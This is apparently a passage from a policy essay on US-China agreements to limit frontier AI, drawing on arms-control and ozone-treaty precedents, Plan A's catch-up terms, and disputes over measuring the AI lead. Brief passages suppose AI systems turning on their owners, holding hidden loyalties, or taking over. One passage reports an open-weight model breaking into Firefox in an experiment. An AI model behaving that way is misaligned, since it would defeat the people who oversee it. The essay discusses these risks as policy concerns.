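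The shift in power explains more. In January 2007, the year Russia suspended the CFE treaty, it held 23,266 weapons of the limited types and was allowed 28,216, so the ceilings were not holding it back. NATO's members in the treaty held 61,281 and were allowed 101,697. The equal ceilings of 1990 had become a 3.6 to 1 disadvantage for Russia without any change to the numbers, because the Warsaw Pact's former members had joined NATO or become independent. Economics and politics also drove many of the cuts. Between 1992 and 1995 the United States reduced its own weapons in Europe by 63 per cent, far more than the treaty required, while Russia reduced its holdings by 41 per cent. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, calls Moscow's persistence with the treaty before giving it up "amazing". If Moscow had thought the original cuts were intolerable, it would probably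 have left sooner.

### An unequal cut in compute

An AI agreement on this model would require the United States to destroy, switch off or hand over chips. In the earlier example of a leader with ten million reference chips and a follower with one million, an equal ceiling of four million would require the leader to give up six million. If the agreement required only a single cut and did not limit production, the leader could replace those chips in about 14 months by adding five million a year. The INF Treaty avoided this problem because it banned production and testing as well as possession.

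The ceiling would also be of little use to a follower that could not import chips, because its own production cannot maintain its current stock. To make the two sides equal in practice, the leader could switch off three million chips and give the follower another three million. Or it could give the follower 4.5 million and switch off none, leaving each side with 5.5 million.

Chips that were only switched off could be running again within days, so China would want the United States to dismantle them under inspection, as American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missiles being destroyed. If the United States handed chips over instead, they would stay in China even if the agreement collapsed. Either way, private companies own most of the chips and would expect compensation, whereas the missiles of 1987 belonged to governments.

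The larger difference is that the United States has more chips than China and is also adding them faster. The Soviet Union traded away an advantage it expected to lose, whereas the United States expects to keep making far more chips than China. As with a training ban, a cut in compute would leave American laboratories with their trained models and research methods. Fewer chips would slow their experiments, so the cut would affect the rate of progress more than a cut in tanks did, but nobody knows by how much.

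China also has no equivalent of the Pershing II to give up. The strongest reason for the United States to cut would be fear of its own AI systems, and that would be a reason to switch chips off but not to send any to China.

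## Clauses that let the follower catch up

A leader that refuses to destroy its chips or hand them over might still agree to a *catch-up clause*, which lets the follower narrow the gap. The clause can apply the limit to the follower at a later date or allow the follower more growth. It can have the leader give the follower money or technology. Or it can keep the follower behind but set a date when the limit expires or the parties must review it.

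The value of a clause depends on what the follower can do with it. The follower in the earlier example has one million reference chips, which last five years, and factories that make 100,000 a year. Even if a treaty let it build freely for ten years, its stock would fall to 500,000 unless it could import chips or expand its factories. A later start date helps a follower that can already build, but one that can't needs chips or the machines to make them.

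### A delay and a fund

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, gave developing countries extra time. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halve it by the end of the 1990s. Article 5 let a developing country delay each step by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have raised its use to more than 300,000 tonnes a year, roughly what the United States used in 1986.

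China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because it offered no firm money for switching to substitutes for CFCs. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase CFCs out completely, by 2000 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing ones, and set up a fund to pay the extra costs of the change. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, chiefly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrial and developing countries hold equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and decisions need a majority of each group.

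The amended Article 5 also states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. If a country reports that it cannot comply because this help fell short, the other parties must consider the complaint before they can start proceedings against it.

The clause worked well. Industrial countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996, which stretched the delay to 14 years. China ended most CFC production in 2007, three years early. Scientists traced much of an unexpected rise after 2012 in emissions of one CFC to eastern China, but emissions from the region then fell back.

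The leading countries gave up very little in the Montreal Protocol because their chemical companies were already developing substitutes and Washington did not see more refrigerators in China as a threat. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. An extra allowance of AI chips, by contrast, would give a rival the very thing the leader worries about.

### The nuclear bargain

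The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) is a closer parallel to AI because it dealt with weapons. Only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counted as nuclear powers. Every other member agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, Article IV promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for civil nuclear energy. Article VI committed all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

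Several American allies without nuclear weapons objected to making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, so Article X provided that its members would decide after 25 years whether to extend it. Article VIII allowed a review conference every five years. When the 25 years ran out in 1995, the non-nuclear states obtained a promise to finish a test ban by 1996, a resolution on the Middle East and a stronger review process. But they extended the treaty indefinitely, so they have had no expiry date to bargain with since.

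Non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the NPT bargain. The nuclear powers answer that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. That is a large cut, but the five have never negotiated together on eliminating their weapons, and all of them are modernising or expanding their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The complaint is therefore mostly right about Article VI. It is also partly right about civil technology, because the 2008 exemption gave India, which never signed the NPT, much of the nuclear trade that the treaty offered as a reward for joining.

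Even so, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most members have stayed because they do not want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons, whatever the great powers do. In the terms of the earlier example, g was large enough to make up for a broken promise. A follower close behind the leader would be harder to satisfy. The states that could most easily have built a bomb and felt most threatened, including India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined.

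The two treaties also delivered their benefits differently. Montreal paid in instalments and let recipients complain if payments fell short. The NPT required the non-nuclear states to give up weapons at once in exchange for later negotiations, with no schedule for the negotiations and no penalty if they didn't happen.

### What Plan A would give China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China (quoted in Axios, *First look*, 2026). In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The scenario includes the most detailed catch-up clause anyone has proposed for AI.

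In *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, each country first declares its chips. The world then pauses training of new models and resumes only under joint rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. New training takes place in data centres with inspectors from several countries, while companies' services to customers stay private. Both governments raise a common ceiling on capability together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the top human experts, and use it to work out how to keep more powerful systems under control.

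Publication removes the American lead in methods. The American lead in chips shrinks as the world builds more of them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives the shares:

| Share of AI compute | United States | China | Others | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |
| In use in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 |
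| Held in reserve | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |

China can catch up without either country giving up any chips. Davidson calculates from the scenario that the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On those figures, the American stock would grow about 4,400-fold and the Chinese stock about 25,000-fold.

The reserve protects the leader. Each country stores chips in the old proportion, beyond the reach of an arrangement that lets either country destroy the other's new data centres. If the agreement collapsed and each destroyed the other's new data centres, the United States would again have ten times China's compute.

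The starting share may be too low. A count by the research group Epoch AI, cited in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, puts China at around 11 per cent of today's AI compute, measured by power use. The forecast assumes about 15 per cent by 2031, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project itself. If China would reach 15 per cent anyway, the plan would add much less than the table suggests. But measuring by power use overstates China's share, because Chinese chips do less work per watt, and McGuire's low estimate of Chinese production suggests a shrinking share.

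### Why its authors want a tie

The plan needs China's signature. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it would appeal to China, which is losing the race, because "an enforced tie would be in their favor". The plan also limits economic growth on both sides to equalise it. Alexander explains that if AI let the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would rise ninefold in ten years. The United States could then crush China, and that prospect would restart the arms race.

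Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, would want other countries to catch up even if China did not demand it. He told Lawfare's podcast in August that several frontier companies in one country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them and put one person in control of all the strongest AI. Published research would also let outside scientists, courts and legislatures see how companies train their models, and check whether any has given its AI a hidden loyalty to its owners.

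In the earlier example, every month of lead is worth something to the leading state, but Kokotajlo thinks a large enough lead would also be dangerous to Americans. He explained this to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) by comparing his plan with the NPT. In both cases, the leading power restrains itself to get a deal. But he thinks a president could use AI to take over the United States, and that AI could turn on its owners, neither of which is true of nuclear weapons. This argument is stronger for American citizens than for their government, which would be giving up power it might expect to use well.

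Plan A's proponents do not expect governments to adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it, and about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it goes ahead. Lawfare's host put the figure at 18 per cent in August, up from 15 before the attack on Hugging Face. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a range of 3 to 15 per cent, and the project's estimate that the agreement would have a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years. Combining that estimate with the most hopeful single figure, 18 per cent, gives about a 9 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids collapse or serious damage for a decade.

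### If the agreement breaks

Davidson's essay is mostly about what happens if the agreement fails. He supports slowing down, but worries that the plan would then leave China stronger. China would have nearly caught up in compute and would know every published algorithm. If both countries raced and neither destroyed the other's data centres, China would be much more likely to win than it is today. If they destroyed each other's data centres, the American advantage in chips would return, but China would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Given China's strength in manufacturing, he thinks it could end up dominant, with a single dictator ruling the world.

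The race would also be faster. Davidson uses an estimate, which he attributes to the project, that ten times as much compute makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. At that rate, a process that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate of three times as fast, which implies about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. Under either estimate, a country would have little time to respond to a rival that broke out. More countries would also have enough chips to try breaking out.

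Kokotajlo replies that destroying the new data centres would return both countries to the compute they had before the deal. That would protect the American lead in chips if the destruction happened, but China would still know what American companies had published. A catch-up clause that gives away knowledge is therefore harder to reverse than one that gives money or an allowance of chips, which the leader can cut off.

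Davidson prefers to start by banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add hardware later if this proved unsafe, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they had already built. This version would leave the ratio of chips close to 10 to 1, so China would catch up only in methods. Davidson admits that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that smaller models may be harder to understand than large ones that reason in plain language. He calls his worry about China "far from decisive" because he thinks the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

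A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected to publication for a different reason. Someone might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. The reader would limit advanced research to people with security clearance and station Chinese and American researchers in each other's laboratories. This would let the follower catch up while keeping the research from criminals and other countries. One of the scenario's authors was open to the idea but feared that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that both governments would know the dangerous method and either could secretly use it.

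### How much catching up both sides would accept

Friedman thinks the plan fails before any of this matters. Access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up would appeal to Beijing, but he calls them the concessions most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. He adds that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one open to foreign inspectors.

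The earlier example can show how wide the disagreement is. In it, p is the chance that without a deal the gap grows to 24 months instead of closing, and g is the value of a deal's shared benefits, measured in months of lead. The leader accepts a deal that leaves a gap of x months when x is at least 24p − g, and the follower accepts it when x is at most 24p + g.

| p | g (months) | Gaps both accept (months) | Freeze at 8 months | Full catch-up |
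|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 to 6.4 | Follower refuses | Both accept |
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 to 12 | Both accept | Leader refuses |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 to 16 | Both accept | Leader refuses |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0 to 24 | Both accept | Both accept |

A catch-up clause is most useful when p is low. When p is 0.1, the follower expects to catch up without help, so it would refuse a freeze but would sign a deal that narrowed the gap to 6.4 months or less. When p is 0.5, the follower would accept a freeze or even a wider gap, so it doesn't need a catch-up clause, and the leader would reject any narrowing.

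Plan A combines full catch-up with a high p. In its 2029 scenario, the United States has a large lead and enough compute to extend it. But a follower in that position would settle for much less than a tie, and the leader would demand much more. With p at 0.5, the leader agrees to full catch-up only if g is at least 12 months, three times the value in the example. If the gap were certain to reach 24 months, g would have to be 24 months. Only the leader's g matters, because the follower would accept a smaller gap whatever it thinks of the danger.

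Twelve months is not absurd for a government that believes, as Kokotajlo does, that its own AI systems will probably turn on it, but it is far too long for one that thinks the risk is small. Friedman's disagreement with the plan is therefore mainly about whether Washington will become that frightened, which the terms of the deal can't settle. Kokotajlo's other argument would help if a president accepted it, because a leading power that saw danger in its own monopoly would count some of the lost lead as a gain.

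In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a similar objection from a commentator named Yishan, that China would accept equality but never a deal that locked in American superiority. Mowshowitz thinks that if Yishan is right, even a wise American government probably could not agree to equality without getting a great deal else in return. But he also argues that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed, and that parties tend to reach a deal when the gains from it are large. He cites the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020, which few people would have predicted that January. Those were emergency measures that each government took for itself, however, and a lasting concession to a rival is harder to get.

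A catch-up clause also helps little when both sides are optimistic. In the earlier case where China puts p at 0.1 and the United States puts it at 0.6, letting negotiators choose any gap lowers the g they need only from 6.4 to 6, which they reach with a gap of 8.4 months.

### Expiry and review

An expiry date gives the follower the prospect that its inferior position will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a limit on AI should end. It starts from a cap on the compute used to train a model, similar to the one proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, and that the United States leads by about seven months.

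Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that listed conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. Most specify only how a single state may leave. Finke therefore distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the cap in steps, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement. Finke judges possible conditions by how well they track the real danger, how easily others can verify them, how much freedom they leave to states, and whether earlier treaties have used them.

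A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the limit would end whether or not AI had become safe. Companies that expect no renewal could also spend the final months preparing to race. Conditions based on progress in safety research would track the danger better, but experts don't agree on what progress would be enough. A rule that ends the limit after a period without serious incidents is simple, but a saboteur could cause an incident to keep the limit in place, and safe operation under a limit does not prove that AI would be safe without one. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI project as one condition for ending the limit. Finke points out that if the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

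Finke's proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to study the ozone layer two years before they agreed to cuts in the Montreal Protocol. The cap would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have up to five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

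*AI 2040* describes the inspection of data centres in detail, but its Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to allow, as the blogger 1a3orn points out in a critique. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators think is dangerous, and the two leaders shout at each other by telephone until they agree to ban it. 1a3orn doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without rules for settling such disputes. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated adding more structure, would accept a better design, and thought even the loose version would improve on the present. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, members review the limits at least every four years and can vote to tighten the schedule for a substance already covered, with the result binding on every member.

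What happens to the agreement if talks fail may matter more than how long its term is. In 1968, the non-nuclear states wanted the NPT to have an end date because it held them behind for as long as it lasted. An AI follower could be in the opposite position. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would draw level with a halted American industry in about a year. A cap would not halt progress completely, but Chinese models might well catch up over five years while American companies still owned most of the world's chips. If the agreement then ended because the parties could not agree, the United States would restart with far more compute. China would have reason to insist that the cap stay in place until both countries agreed to lift it, and the United States would have reason to prefer Finke's version.

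## Disagreement over who is ahead

The expiry of a cap on AI favours whichever side expects to restart from the better position. The American and Chinese governments disagree about what that position will be, and the published evidence partly supports each view. Such a dispute can block an agreement that would benefit both.

### When both sides expect to win

In the earlier example, suppose that g, the value of the shared benefits, is four months, and that China puts p, the chance that the gap widens, at 10 per cent while the United States puts it at 70. China then expects to lose 5.6 months of position in a freeze, and the United States expects to lose 8.8. Both refuse, because each expects to lose more than the benefits are worth. If the true chance were one in three, each would have gained four months by signing.

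Better terms would not make the deal acceptable to both sides. The leader's minimum gap is still 24p − g and the follower's maximum is still 24p + g, but each now uses its own estimate of p. A gap that suits both exists only if 24 times the difference between the estimates is no more than 2g. When g is four months, the estimates can differ by at most a third. Here they differ by 0.6, so the United States would insist on a lead of at least 12.8 months, and China would accept at most 6.4.

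The two governments would not have to agree completely. If a joint study moved China's estimate to 25 per cent and the American estimate to 55 per cent, both would accept a gap between 9.2 and 10 months, but the deal would have to let the American lead widen slightly.

A dispute about the present gap does less harm to a freeze than a dispute about where the gap is heading, but it can still matter. A follower that puts p at 10 per cent refuses a freeze if it thinks it is eight months behind but accepts if it thinks it is four months behind, because it has less ground to lose. In practice, governments also judge the future largely from the present. If the agreement requires cuts to a common level, the present count determines how much each side must give up.

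### Counting bombers, missiles and soldiers

In the 1950s American officials repeatedly overestimated Soviet forces. In 1956 they projected as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, and Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget. The Soviet Union built fewer than 200. John F. Kennedy then made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, with better satellite photographs, it had lowered the figure to between 10 and 25, which was still above the true number of about four.

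The United States wanted to build more weapons before accepting any limit because it believed it was behind the Soviet Union, when in fact it was ahead. This mistake suited the Soviet government. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles, and in 1955 the government had rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection, which would have revealed how few bombers it had.

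American estimates also erred in the other direction. Those of the mid-1960s were too low, and the Soviet Union passed the American total of land-based missiles sooner than analysts had expected. Partly for that reason, critics accused the CIA of complacency, and in 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders study the same intelligence as the agency's analysts. The best-known panel, Team B, was led by the historian Richard Pipes and concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. It projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines but suggested that one might exist. Its conclusions leaked within weeks, and opponents of SALT II used them to argue against the treaty. Reagan's later claim of Soviet superiority drew on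 the same view.

The clearest case of a disputed count blocking a deal is the Vienna talks on troops in central Europe, which ran from October 1973 to February 1989. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to 700,000 ground troops, and by 1978 the Warsaw Pact had accepted that ceiling in principle. But the Pact said it had 805,000 ground troops, and NATO's estimate was about 150,000 higher. The Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by its own count and about 255,000 by NATO's. Neither side could accept the other's figure without admitting that it had been wrong or had lied.

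In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting on agreed troop figures. It proposed small first cuts of 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops, then a three-year freeze with 30 inspections a year. The Warsaw Pact objected to the inspections, and the talks ended without a treaty. A few days before they closed, the Pact published its own comparison, listing 59,470 Pact tanks and 30,690 NATO tanks. NATO had put the figures at 51,500 and 16,424. The totals were still far apart, but for the first time both alliances said that the Pact had many more tanks. Negotiations on the CFE treaty opened the next month.

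### Measuring the AI lead in 2026

Nobody can count AI capability from a satellite. Analysts measure the lead by testing models or by adding up chips, and the latest results vary a great deal:

| Measure | Latest result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, Chinese models against American | 7 months behind on average, range 4 to 14 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Epoch index, open-weight models against closed | 4 months behind on average | January to May 2026 |
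| Users' votes on Arena | Top American model 2.7% ahead | March 2026 |
| US and British government cyber test | Kimi K3 32.2%, top American models 76.2% | July 2026 |
| Open-weight models against closed, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months behind | October 2026 |
| Where AI chips have landed | United States 72%, China about 10% | Since 2022 |
| Output of AI computing power | China about 2% of American firms' output | 2026 forecast |

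Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. For 2026, the best substitute for a figure for Chinese models is the gap Epoch AI found between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one.

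The estimated gap in months depends on how analysts convert scores into time. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has an American predecessor with exactly the same score. An analyst can measure from the American model just below it, which overstates the gap, from the one just above it, which understates it, or from a smooth trend line. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3, and the nearest American models were o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) and o1 (142.7, December 2024). The gap was therefore about four months measured from o1-mini, about one from o1, and about two from a trend line.

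The 2026 figure has the same problem. The average gap of four months was eight points on the index. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate eight points takes almost seven months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Alibaba's Qwen3, a Chinese model from July 2025, ran from 141.9 to 148.4, which is more than five months of progress at the same rate.

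Stanford University's AI index gives the smallest gap. According to Business Today (2026), its 2026 edition concluded that the difference in performance had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. On Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, leading models score about 1,500, so the American lead of 2.7 per cent is roughly 40 points. Users would therefore prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. Many everyday questions are now too easy to separate the best models, so votes on them are probably a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks.

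In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute included a harder task in their assessment of Kimi K3. The test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known software weakness and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. The overall scores in the table come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models. Beijing may distrust a test run by Washington, but K3's weights are public, so Chinese researchers could repeat it.

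A large gap in scores can correspond to a short delay. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model level with the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. A model that is behind can also still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

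### Chips installed and chips produced

The same newsletter's figures on where the world's chips have ended up give the United States about seven times China's compute, compared with ten times in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The output figure is McGuire's, and the comparison of Huawei with Nvidia that Anthropic cites gives a similar one. Both compare Chinese with American output, so neither contradicts the 41 per cent that Chinese researchers cite, which is Chinese companies' share of the AI chips shipped in China.

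Estimates of who is ahead also depend on whether they count installed chips or new production. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, chips added in the past 12 months make up about 60 per cent of the installed stock, so a country's share of the stock soon follows its share of new supply. If China has 10 per cent of the stock and receives 3 per cent of next year's additions, its share will fall to about 6 per cent. An American official who looks at output will therefore expect the gap to widen and set p high. A Chinese official who looks at model scores will see that the gap has stayed at several months for three years despite the shortage of chips, and will set p lower.

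### Why the same evidence supports both

The indices cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI's own measurements, discussed below, include an internal model well ahead of anything it has released, so the public scores probably understate the American lead. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, but they have published many of their best ones.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, makes Chinese scores harder to interpret. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, test scores overstate what Chinese laboratories could do alone, and their progress would slow if American companies blocked the practice. But a distilled model can still do whatever it scores well on. Its origin is therefore irrelevant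 to the danger it poses today, though it may matter more than the score for forecasting the gap.

Chip counts miss hardware that is smuggled or rented to customers abroad. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips, as many as Washington allowed a single Chinese company to buy in May. Rented chips are probably the larger omission. A chip in a Malaysian data centre counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese laboratory uses it. The November rule on overseas data centres has made the supply of rented chips uncertain.

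There is also a dispute about what the race is about. Caixin Global (2026), summarising the Stanford index, reports that the United States leads in notable models, by 50 to 30, and in private investment, while China leads in scientific publications and robots. If AI's main effects come first through systems that improve themselves inside data centres, China's advantages in robots, electric power and manufacturing will matter little until later.

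### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In late November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that all laboratories could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before a model learns to hold conversations or write programs, developers train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. If the model gives the correct tokens of a new text the probabilities q₁ to qₙ, its loss and perplexity are:

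loss = −(1/n)(ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ), and perplexity = e^loss

*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss (lower is better) as about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wanted developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

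Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss would make a poor limit by itself. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and developers could game it. A cap on pretraining would also push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

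The first objection is strong. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point gap is about 19 months of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A cap on loss set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025.

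Ivanov's small study, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a cap would slow progress now. It fits a line that predicts the Epoch scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behaved the same way, a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that they may not. Laboratories under a cap would also presumably move researchers and chips to the later stages of training, so progress may slow by less than half.

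A company could game the formula. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing one, since ln 0 is minus infinity, yet it could be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect auditors to catch such crude tricks. They worry more about unclear cases, such as a company that changes how it divides text into tokens or trains its model to predict several tokens at once. They also warn that laboratories would keep discovering better methods that they could not use under the cap, and that capabilities could jump if the cap ended or a rival stole the methods. Even so, they support the proposal as part of a larger set of limits, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

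### What a shared assessment would need

Two rival states would first need a common test. Perplexity scores from different laboratories are not comparable if each laboratory uses its own text and tokens. Ivanov's method could help, because it adjusts for how each model divides text and uses only material published after all the models had finished training. A neutral body could run every model on a new, secret set of texts. It would also need to test what models can do after reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure.

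The second requirement is access to unreleased models. If a Chinese developer has published the version of a model from before the later stages of training, anyone with enough hardware can measure its loss. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this for their newest systems. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Those evaluators would report to the public and to governments, but Beijing might not believe them. It might demand Chinese inspectors or a jointly chosen body, and Washington would fear espionage.

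Each side would lose something different by revealing its position. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. The figures also indicate which methods are working. OpenAI's loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 after a long flat period, and every rival can infer from this that larger or better pretraining is worth the money. A Chinese laboratory with few chips would find that valuable.

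China would risk exposing its weaknesses and secrets. An honest count of its chips would include smuggled ones and might show Washington which smuggling routes to close. An honest test of its models might reveal that they depend heavily on distillation, which would encourage Americans to think that tighter controls could stop China's progress. The Soviet Union faced similar exposure in October 1961, when an American deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons. Many historians count the exposure of Soviet weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

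Bargaining gives both sides a reason to mislead. In the example, if both governments put p at one in six, they would accept any gap from zero to eight months, and if both put it at one half, any gap from eight to 16 months. China therefore gains by persuading the United States that China is about to catch up, and the United States gains by persuading China that it never will. As a result, neither can take the other's published figures at face value, even if they are accurate.

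Inspectors could reveal less by reporting only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold, not its score. NATO's 1985 offer would similarly have started the cuts without settling how many soldiers the Pact had. A threshold report might be enough to enforce a cap, but it would do little to bring the two governments' forecasts closer together. While the forecasts differ as much as they do in the example, neither government would agree to a cap.

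## Freeze, ceiling, ratio and headroom applied to compute

Even if the two governments agreed on who was ahead and by how much, they would still have to choose a formula. To compare the options, suppose the world's AI compute is 100 units, of which the United States has 80, China 8 and other countries 12. Plan A begins with these shares.

Compute matters because it speeds up research, so each outcome also needs to be converted into research speed. In Gan's model, speed is proportional to the square root of the compute that a country puts into research. Four times the compute doubles the speed, and a tenfold advantage makes the leader about 3.2 times as fast. Gan assumed the square root and did not measure it. With an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a tenfold advantage would make the leader about twice as fast, and with 0.7, about five times as fast.

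### One example through every formula

The baseline for comparison is a year without an agreement. The world's compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the United States took 80 per cent of the new chips and China took 3 per cent, the United States would end the year with 200 units of compute and China with 12.5.

Besides a freeze, an equal ceiling and a fixed ratio, negotiators could agree on *headroom*, an amount by which a side may grow under the limit. The table sets China's present speed to 1 and assumes that each country uses its full allowance.

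| Terms | US units | Chinese units | Compute ratio | US speed | Chinese speed | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 80 | 80 | 80 | 1 to 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1 to 1 |
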